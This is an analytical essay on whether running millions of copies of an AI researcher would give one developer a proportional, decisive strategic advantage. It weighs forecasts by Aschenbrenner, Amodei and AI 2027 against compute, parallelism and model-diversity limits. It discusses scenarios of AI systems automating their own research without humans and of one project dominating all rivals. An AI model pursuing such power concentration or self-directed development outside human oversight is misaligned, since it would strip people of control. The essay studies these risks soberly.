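# Would millions of copies of a top AI researcher bring a proportional strategic advantage?

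## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones. Several influential forecasters argue that this will end in an extreme concentration of power. They reason that once an AI system can do everything a top AI researcher does, its owner can run thousands or millions of copies, since copying software costs almost nothing and the copies need only computers to run on. Rivals who still rely on human researchers could not keep up, so the owner would pull ahead in AI, then in every technology that AI can speed up, and end up with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

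A copy here means one running instance of a trained AI model. All copies of a model share the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. *Research labour* is the thinking, coding and planning that people or AI systems do for research. Much of the dispute is about how much progress each extra unit of research labour produces. Even if every copy is brilliant, a million copies might produce a million times the progress of one, or only ten times.

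### Where the claim comes from

The oldest part of the argument is about machines designing better machines, and it doesn't involve copies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later recast this as a question of how large a return a mind gets from investing its effort in improving minds.

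The link from better machines to power over others comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a single AI project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the whole world. He called this position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that what counts as decisive depends on the situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

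Mass copying is central to *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the computers of 2027 to be able to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers day and night, while a leading laboratory at the time of writing had a few hundred. These automated researchers would compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and the resulting systems would provide a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage". But this speed-up is only tenfold. Aschenbrenner states that a million times more research effort will not make research a million times faster, because the automated researchers would have no more computing power for their experiments than human researchers have.

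The best-known image comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay is mainly about what such a country could improve, including medicine and poverty, and it rejects the idea that the world would change within days: "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." By January 2026, Amodei was using the same image to warn about national security (Fortune, 2026).

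The most detailed version of the claim is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), about a fictional American company that automates its own research step by step and whose rivals start three to nine months behind. Even in this story, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer raise the pace of algorithmic progress only fourfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but that so much detail makes any one version less likely to come true.

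Chan, Winter and colleagues made a more cautious statement in September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that one leading developer already has enough computing power for a workforce equal to millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more of it to run than today's systems do. They call the evidence on what would follow preliminary and sometimes mixed.

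The strictly proportional claim, that a million copies would bring a million times the advantage, is hard to find in the texts that made the argument famous. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and *AI 2027* all expect large losses in the steps between the copies and the result, but still expect the result to be enormous.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Work on one starts with ideas, such as changing the network's structure, using cleaner data, or rewarding good answers differently. Many of the important ideas were simple. Aschenbrenner's examples include adding a layer's input back onto its output and fixing a mistake in how earlier researchers had run their tests.

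Researchers then try the idea on a small model, which can take little computing power. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed eight processors for a few days. If the idea helps, they use scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, to predict whether it will still help in a model thousands of times larger. The prediction can be wrong, so developers also run larger and more expensive tests before they commit to the idea.

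The large training run comes last. The developer trains a network to predict roughly an internet's worth of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks such as writing working code. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A frontier run can now last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and having many brilliant researchers does not obviously shorten it.

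All of this uses *compute*, the field's word for computing power. A developer divides its compute among several jobs:

- testing research ideas (*experiment compute*)
- training new models
- generating data to train them on
- running copies that work inside the company
- serving customers

The total number of chips is fixed at any moment, so a company that gives a data centre to automated researchers has to take it from another use, which may be the experiments those researchers want to run. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million allows for this by setting aside half of the chips.

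A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using the same compute better. The second route is called *software progress*, and it comes from improvements in algorithms, data and methods. The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), separates gains in efficiency (the same performance for less compute) from gains in capability (performance that no earlier system had). Efficiency is easier to measure. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch, another research group, that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Nobody has a comparable number for what OpenAI gained by turning the text predictor GPT-3.5 into the conversational ChatGPT. Software progress therefore has no agreed unit, so any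 claim that it rises in proportion to something else is also vague.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip technology as a feedback loop of its own. Hardware gains usually have to wait years for factories and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out, while a company can put better software to work almost at once. Most of the argument about copies is therefore about software.

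AI systems already do a growing share of this work at the leading companies. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By the same figures, the share of research and development they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

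### The argument as seven premises

The argument starts from a condition, that some model can do the whole job of a top AI researcher. Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Clark works at Anthropic and calls the view a reluctant one. If the condition holds, the conclusion still needs seven further claims:

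1. A developer can run very many copies of the model.
2. *N* copies supply *N* researchers' worth of research labour.
3. AI progress rises in proportion to research labour.
4. The gains compound instead of fading.
5. Faster AI progress carries over to other technologies.
6. The resulting lead over rivals is large, and it lasts.
7. Such a lead gives its holder power over rivals.

People who reject the conclusion often disagree about which premise fails. Some reject premise 3 because they think experiments would slow the copies down. Others accept that research would speed up but doubt that this would give one project the lead. Kokotajlo (2019) reports an objection of this kind that he had heard several times, that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, so we should expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many competitors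 who trade with and steal from one another.

### What "proportional" means

Economists measure proportionality with *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. An elasticity of 1 means proportional returns. If the elasticity stays the same at every scale, it works as an exponent, so that multiplying the input by *N* multiplies the output by *N* raised to that power:

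output multiplier = *N*^(elasticity)

With an exponent of 1, a million copies produce a million times the output of one copy. With an exponent of 0.5 they produce a thousand times as much, and with 0.25 about thirty-two times as much. Aschenbrenner's numbers, a millionfold rise in effort for a tenfold rise in speed, imply an exponent of about 0.17.

When each step gives less than proportional returns, the exponents multiply. Suppose that research labour grows with the number of copies to the power 0.5, and progress grows with research labour to the power 0.5. Either step alone would still turn a million copies into a thousandfold gain. Together they give an exponent of 0.25, so a million copies produce only about 32 times as much progress as one. An argument with several "nearly proportional" steps can therefore reach a result that is far from proportional.

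The quality of each copy is separate from the exponent. Aschenbrenner stresses that automated researchers could read every paper in the field, check each line of code for as long as it takes, and skip the training that new employees need, because a company would train one and replicate it. These advantages make each copy more valuable, but they don't determine how much the millionth copy adds when 999,999 others are already at work.

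The actual exponent also need not stay constant. Amodei borrows an example from economics in which an air force needs both planes and pilots, so extra pilots help a lot until the planes run out and very little after that. An exponent measured on a team of ten researchers, or a field of ten thousand, may be badly wrong for a hundred million.

Proportionality also depends on different factors at each premise. The number of copies (premise 1) depends on the number of chips and how much computing power each copy needs, so twice the chips should run roughly twice the copies. Whether those copies amount to as many researchers (premise 2) depends on how much they duplicate one another's work and how much of the research has to happen in sequence. Progress (premise 3) is probably limited by the compute available for experiments. Five researchers from leading AI companies gave that answer in Forethought's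 *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), when interviewers asked them to imagine 900 times as much research labour.

Whether progress compounds (premise 4) depends on a threshold. Better software gives the developer more or better automated researchers, who look for the next improvement, which is harder to find than the last. Aschenbrenner's test is whether, after a tenfold improvement, the next one is more or less than ten times harder. If it is less, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of hardware, producing a *software intelligence explosion*. If it is more, progress eventually slows, though the developer may advance a long way first. A high speed is weak evidence of where progress will stop. In an example from *AI 2027*, human researchers would exhaust a field in five to ten years. AI researchers working a hundred times faster would exhaust it in 18 to 37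 days and then be stuck too.

No single elasticity describes the carry-over to other technologies (premise 5), because fields differ in how long researchers must wait for physical processes. In biology, for example, even the best researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Even so, Amodei thinks having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

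The lead (premise 6) depends on how fast a developer progresses relative to its rivals. A rival may also have copies, in which case only the ratio between the two workforces matters. A developer with ten times as many copies as its nearest competitor would move ten times as fast if the exponent were 1, but only about 1.8 times as fast if it were 0.25. Low returns to copies therefore slow the leader's progress and also reduce the value of having more copies than anyone else.

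Power (premise 7) may not vary smoothly with the lead. A lead of a few months might be worth nothing or be decisive, depending on what the rival can still do in reply. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant disputed the estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The participant argued that a project need not match the whole world economy if it can overpower the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

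The conclusion can hold even if the gains are much less than proportional. A million copies would not multiply today's labour by a million, because the companies already employ people. Chan and colleagues compare millions of automated researchers with the thousands now employed, which is roughly a thousandfold increase. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, guesses that the people behind the biggest innovations number only in the "double digits", and on that count the increase is far larger. With the smaller increase and an overall exponent of 0.5, research runs about thirty-two times faster, and a decade of progress at the old pace would take under four months if that speed held. Hardly anyone who worries about a decisive lead needs the first three premises to show more than that. The conclusion could also fail even if every step up to faster technology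 were perfectly proportional, because a rival two months behind, with as many chips, might still end up with nearly the same power.

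## How many copies could run, and how fast

Language models write in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word, and a chip can generate a limited number per second. Forecasters estimate how many AI researchers a stock of chips could run by dividing the number of tokens the chips can generate by the number one researcher's work takes.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* does this arithmetic for OpenAI in late 2025. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard top-end AI chip of 2024. Based on GPT-5's computing needs, Epoch estimated that this hardware could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Based on users' messages, it estimated that the hardware was producing about 20 trillion. The combined median was 19 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 460 per second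 per H100-equivalent.

The human side of the division, the number of tokens in a person's working day, is less certain. People think far more than they write, so Epoch started from an estimate of the speed of thought, 380 words a minute. That is about 30,000 tokens an hour, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million digital workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought. On software tasks from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do unaided, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate the same chips could run only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Epoch's overall median was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

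Some earlier forecasters compared the computing power of chips and brains instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips had the computing power of only about 100,000 human brains.

### A worked example for 2026

Define a *human-speed copy* as one that gets through an hour of human work every hour, day and night. The number of them is:

chips × share running research copies × tokens per second per chip × 3,600 ÷ tokens per hour of human work

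Anthropic is a convenient case because its spending is public. These are rough values for late 2026:

- **Chips: 5 million H100-equivalents.** Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, or close to $40 billion a year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to *AI 2027*, expected a leading company to pay $30 billion in 2026 for an average of 4 million H100-equivalents. At that price, $40 billion pays for a little over 5 million.
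- **Share: one tenth.** This is an assumption, and the company could change it overnight.
- **Output: 500 tokens per second per chip.** This is Epoch's 2025 figure, rounded up. It may be low for newer hardware. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same year, so each unit of it now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work. Larger models would push the other way.
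- **Work: 300,000 tokens per human hour.** This is near the middle of the range for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, counting in multiples.

The result is 3 million human-speed copies. A tenth of the compute bill is $4 billion, so each one costs about $1,300 a year.

If any one of these values is wrong by a factor of three, the answer becomes 1 million or 9 million. If all four are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, it becomes 37,000 or 240 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a fairer range is perhaps 330,000 to 27 million, a factor of nine either way. A threefold error in the chip count matters least, because it would only shift the date when the developer reaches a given number of copies by about a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

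Li and Bye (2026) reach a similar answer by a different method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They use projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many top-end chips the world could build, then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Agents on the most capable models would supply as many weekly hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, this means 33 to 167 million agents running at any moment.

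Dean projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Dividing Li and Bye's agent count by that stock gives 0.3 to 1.7 agents per chip, so the 500,000 chips in the example would run roughly 170,000 to 830,000 agents. These would match 3 million human-speed copies if each agent worked 4 to 18 times as fast as a person, which is plausible.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents if everyone used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. A developer that needs top-level researchers probably can't use that model.

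### Why long reasoning makes a copy dearer

Only a small share of the tokens an agent uses reaches the user. A model working on a hard problem writes long chains of reasoning, tries approaches that fail and starts again, so it uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens to do an hour of human work as a person would think in that hour.

Memory also limits how many copies can run, which a token count doesn't show. To write each new token, a model uses everything earlier in its working text. The chip stores a record of that text, the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to process it all again, and the record grows as the agent reads files and collects results. Dean's example is a specialised chip of 2027 serving a very large model. Once the model is loaded, the chip has room for about 440 copies if each holds 20,000 tokens of working text, but only about 44 if each holds 200,000, as a researcher deep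 in a project easily might.

Memory is already a problem for companies that serve agents. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The agents were mostly rereading what they had already seen. Rereading stored text takes less calculation than writing, but it ties up memory that another copy could use. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis describe operators moving some of the stored text into slower memory to make room. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore rates chips on memory and the links between chips, as well as on raw speed. An estimate based only on operations per second will tend to overstate how many copies could run.

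### The published estimates in one unit

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed makes the main forecasts comparable. Aschenbrenner's figure of a hundred million is already expressed as the equivalent number of copies at human speed. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of Aschenbrenner's essays, adds that the copies might run 10 to 100 times faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes 30,000 copies of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed.

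| Estimate | Hardware | Copies and speed | Human-speed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | half of a 2027 fleet | 100 million human equivalents | 100 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million workers, eight hours a day | 2.3 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 6% of one company's compute | 300,000 at about 27× | 8 million |
| Dean, late 2027 | 6% of one company's compute | 600,000 at about 51× | 31 million |
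| Forethought, 2025 | none specified | 30,000 at 30× | 0.9 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | the world's new AI chips, 2025–2027 | 33–167 million, speed not given | 33–167 million before any speed-up |
| Worked example, 2026 | a tenth of Anthropic's compute | any mix | 3 million |

Dean's speeds in the table are tokens per second divided by Epoch's rate for human thought, so they treat a model's token as equal to a person's. If Dean's copies needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, the 8 million would fall to between 250,000 and 2.5 million. Dean's summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed, which is more generous than the detailed table behind it.

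To have something fixed to model, Forethought defined automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Because Forethought chose these numbers for its model, they are a poor guide to how many copies the chips could support.

The one-company estimates of how many copies could run differ by a factor of about 110. If progress rises with the square root of research labour, the resulting estimates of progress differ by a factor of only about ten. All of the estimates are also far above the human workforce at the frontier companies, which Epoch puts at around 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. The first premise seems to hold for any model that costs about as much to run as today's.

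### Trading number for speed

A developer can run the same hardware as a large, slow workforce or a small, fast one. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory before it can write a token, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies at once, so operators group requests into batches. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip's total output is highest when it serves many clients together. Small batches make each copy faster but waste much of the chip's capacity. Splitting one model across several chips helps only until the chips spend too long communicating.

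Dean calculates both ends of this range for 1,000 specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With full batches, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, about five times the speed of human thought. With batches of ten and the model spread over ten chips, they run only 1,000 copies, but at 1,350 tokens per second, about 160 times human speed. The faster setup produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

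Running fewer, faster copies might still be the better choice, because a faster researcher avoids some of the losses of adding researchers in parallel. In Forethought's simple model, 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8 times, while making every researcher 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5 times. With that model's exponents, Dean's 1,000 fast copies would deliver nearly 90 per cent of the progress of the 440,000 slow ones. The best choice is probably somewhere in between. Dean expects developers to value number and speed about equally through 2027, then to favour speed.

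The table doesn't show this difference because it uses a common unit. In the same model, 900 times as many researchers working at normal speed would make progress about 8 times faster, while 30 times as many working 30 times faster would make progress 15 times faster.

### What else the chips could be doing

In Dean's forecast, running research copies takes 1 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 6 per cent in late 2027. Over the same period, the share used for experiments rises from 4 to 35 per cent, while training runs fall from 40 to 20 and serving customers from 33 to 13. Dean stopped at 6 per cent because running more copies would have left the company with too little compute to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research labour and experiment compute each limit how useful the other is.

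Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as a public measure of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that AI-driven work took about 12 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. That figure leaves out the chips that serve customers, so it isn't directly comparable with Dean's 6 per cent.

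The true cost of a research copy is what a customer would have paid for the same chips, which may be well above $1,300 a year. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Bye, 2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that turns customers away to run research copies also has less money for its next data centre. A government-funded project could forgo that revenue for longer than a company could.

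### What copying a top researcher adds

These figures measure hours of work without accounting for its quality. Current models still fall short on quality. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

If a future model did match the best people, each copy might be worth much more than an average researcher, because scientific output is very unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of scientists with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred with one paper, about one has ten. Paper counts are a poor measure of the work's value, but people in AI describe a similar pattern in their field. Davidson guesses that only dozens of people drive the biggest innovations.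 Transformer notes that Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million, which fits this pattern, though a company may also pay that much to learn a rival's methods or to weaken it.

Forethought expects the best human researcher to be worth "much more than 30 average human researchers". It also cites an analysis for *AI 2027*, which estimates that a superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times faster and a superhuman AI researcher would make it 417 times faster. Much of the gap comes from *research taste*, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. These are forecasters' judgements, and nobody has yet had a superhuman AI researcher to test.

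The advantage of copying a top researcher instead of an average one depends on why the top researcher is better. If the top researcher does the work of 30 average researchers, a rival could match that by running 30 times as many average copies. But if the top researcher picks experiments that the others would never think of, extra average copies are a poor substitute.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when compute is scarce, a company should run no copies at all of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's, because the chips would be better used to test the human's ideas. That seems too strong, since copies also write code, find bugs and stop bad experiments early. But it does explain why the quality of the copies' ideas could matter more than the number of copies.

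A star's record may overstate what a copy would achieve, because stars have strong colleagues, better data and first pick of the problems. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that recognition also builds on itself, with famous scientists getting more credit and resources for similar work. But some of these advantages would carry over to copies, since every copy inside a company could use the same data and have other copies as assistants.

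Millions of copies of a top researcher could not each have the original's first pick of problems or share of the hardware. If the original works on the most promising idea, the ten-thousandth copy would work on a much less promising one. If Anthropic gave a third of its 5 million chips to experiments, a thousand human researchers would have about 1,700 each, while 3 million human-speed copies would have about half a chip each. The first few dozen copies could therefore each be worth nearly as much as the original, but the average over millions would be far lower.

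## What is lost when copies work in parallel

A million copies would not do a million times as much research as one, even if exchanging messages took no time or compute. Some would repeat discoveries others had already made, and some would have nothing useful to do until an earlier step was finished. Because they all run on the same weights, they would also tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. The time and compute needed for communication and management would add to these losses.

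### Duplicated work

The economist Charles Jones built duplication into a model of economic growth in 1995. In simplified form, the model is:

new ideas per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The exponent λ, the *parallel exponent*, describes how the rate of discovery changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, the rate rises in proportion to the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

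*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls the loss "stepping on toes". Two researchers who don't know of each other may discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or companies may knowingly race for a patent that only one can get. Copies owned by one company should mostly avoid deliberate races, since the company gains nothing by racing against itself, but they could still duplicate work by accident.

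*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that because research is uncertain, it usually makes sense to try several approaches to a problem at once. But scientists of similar ability who choose projects with highly correlated risks will tend to succeed at the same things, so ten attempts at a hard problem are worth much more than one only if they can fail for different reasons.

Published estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams derived theirs from the financial return to research spending. In their model, λ equals that return times research's share of output, divided by productivity growth. Using deliberately low values for the return (30 per cent) and the share (2.2 per cent), and productivity growth of 1.25 per cent, they got a minimum of about 0.5. They doubt Samuel Kortum's earlier estimate of about 0.2 because it used patent counts, which are hard to interpret,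 and a somewhat different model.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates of λ and found an average of around 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research by labour and lower when they covered only rich countries. Both conditions apply to a leading AI company, so the average is a poor guide to its λ.

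Forecasters of AI progress have little better evidence. The two speed-ups in Forethought's simple model, one from more researchers and one from faster researchers, imply a λ of about 0.6. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the work saw no justification for its estimate of the losses from parallel labour, which seems a fair criticism.

The economic estimates may not apply to copies. In Jones and Williams's data, American industrial research grew about fourfold in forty years, while copies could multiply a company's research workforce a thousandfold within months. The estimates also reflect patent races, and probably a fall in average talent as countries hired more researchers. Copies avoid both problems, so their λ could be higher than human researchers'. But copies are much more alike than people are, which could lower it.

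### Steps that have to happen in sequence

Some losses would remain even if no two copies ever did the same work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers split the rest evenly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

When *s* is one tenth, ten workers finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a million finish it just under ten times as fast. With a constant λ above zero, by contrast, a company could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. A λ measured on small increases in staff could therefore greatly overstate what a million copies would achieve.

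Suppose one researcher needs 100 days to test a new way of training a model. Suppose also that people can share most of the thinking, but ten days of it has to happen in sequence. For example, nobody can design the second test until someone has understood the first. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | One researcher | Ten researchers | Unlimited researchers | One researcher, ten times as fast |
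|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work and choose an idea | 15 days | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Write the code | 35 | 5.3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Find and fix mistakes | 20 | 3.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpret the first test and design the second | 10 | 3.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Check the result and write it up | 10 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the two tests to run | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **28** | **20** | **19** |

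Ten researchers finish 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of researchers can finish more than five times as fast.

A company could split a million copies among thousands of projects running side by side, and Amdahl's law wouldn't limit how many of them finish. But when projects build on one another, the law does limit how soon they finish. If ten projects take at least 20 days each and each needs the result of the one before, the last result arrives after 200 days at the earliest, no matter how many other projects the company is running.

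### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

In this example, one researcher working ten times as fast finishes sooner than an unlimited number working at normal speed. The fast researcher shortens every step that involves thinking, even those that must happen in sequence, but not the wait for the tests. The fast researcher also has no colleagues whose work could overlap.

Forecasters therefore distinguish between speeding researchers up and adding more of them. Ryan Greenblatt defines both in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's statement about how much its Mythos model helped its staff. The *serial* acceleration from a company's AI tools is how much faster its employees would have to be at everything, including meetings, to make up for losing the tools. *Parallel* acceleration instead measures how much larger the company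 would have to be, if it added similar people, to make up for the same loss. Greenblatt considers a parallel acceleration "much less useful" than a serial one of the same size.

Greenblatt's best guess is that, with experiment compute held fixed, research progress rises with researchers' serial speed to the power 0.55, though he also finds exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.55, making every researcher four times as fast would speed up research about 2.1 times. A separate exponent, λ, determines how much research labour extra researchers supply. If λ is 0.5, having four times as many researchers is equivalent to only doubling everyone's speed, which would make research about 1.5 times as fast.

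Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same distinction when estimating that AI tools speed up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold. Cotra compares this to putting each researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for every day outside, and warns against picturing it as a team of ten per researcher. Cotra adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people. A low λ alone doesn't imply this, since even with a λ of 0.3, about 2,200 times as many researchers would be enough. The claim makes sense only if something like Amdahl's limit also applies.

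### How alike the copies' ideas are

Human researchers differ in what they have studied, whom they have worked with and which ideas they find promising. Copies of one model start out identical. Their work diverges only because they receive different instructions and material, and because the model chooses each token partly at random.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much difference the randomness makes. They gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were, up to a maximum of 1, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Using different models added less variety than one might expect,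 as average similarity between models still ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain the whole effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, and 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, and neither team collected answers from people for comparison.

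*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study by Moon and colleagues in which each extra AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than each extra human-written one. The gap widened as the collection grew, so it may be especially large with a million copies.

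*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to research, in which 12 frontier models were asked for hypotheses in two natural sciences. Ten hypotheses from one model contained about 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from different models contained only 3.6. If the number of distinct hypotheses kept growing as the same power of the total, the exponents would be about 0.46 and 0.56, close to the middle of the range for λ. But ten hypotheses are too few to support a confident extrapolation to a million, and a distinct hypothesis may still be a bad one.

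Bisht and colleagues attribute part of the sameness to the last stage of training, which rewards models for answers that human raters prefer and so pushes them towards familiar views. Adding a second copy as a critic doesn't fix this, because the critic can only choose among ideas the first copy has produced.

### Shared mistakes

Copies also tend to make the same errors, which makes them worse at checking one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With *k* judges and an average correlation *c*, the number of independent votes is:

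effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

The nine models in Kohli's panel of judges supplied about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators on the same measure. As more judges are added, the number of independent votes approaches one divided by the correlation between judges, so even a million judges with this panel's correlation would supply only 2.6. Copies of a single model would probably do worse. The two most similar models in the panel had a correlation of 0.60, which would limit any number of judges to 1.7 independent votes.

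Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found shared failures in mathematics too. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent of the total. With so few problems, a few errors in the answer key would change that figure noticeably. In a pool of 15 models, errors were more closely correlated within a model family than between families. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

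These results matter less when copies work on different questions, because their answers aren't combined by vote. They matter most for judgements that only another copy reviews, such as whether an experiment is worth running or whether a surprising result is due to a mistake. If every copy weighs the evidence the same way, they may all favour the same approach and leave the second-best one untried. A shared blind spot does less damage when a test can expose it, for example by showing that a new training method doesn't improve the model.

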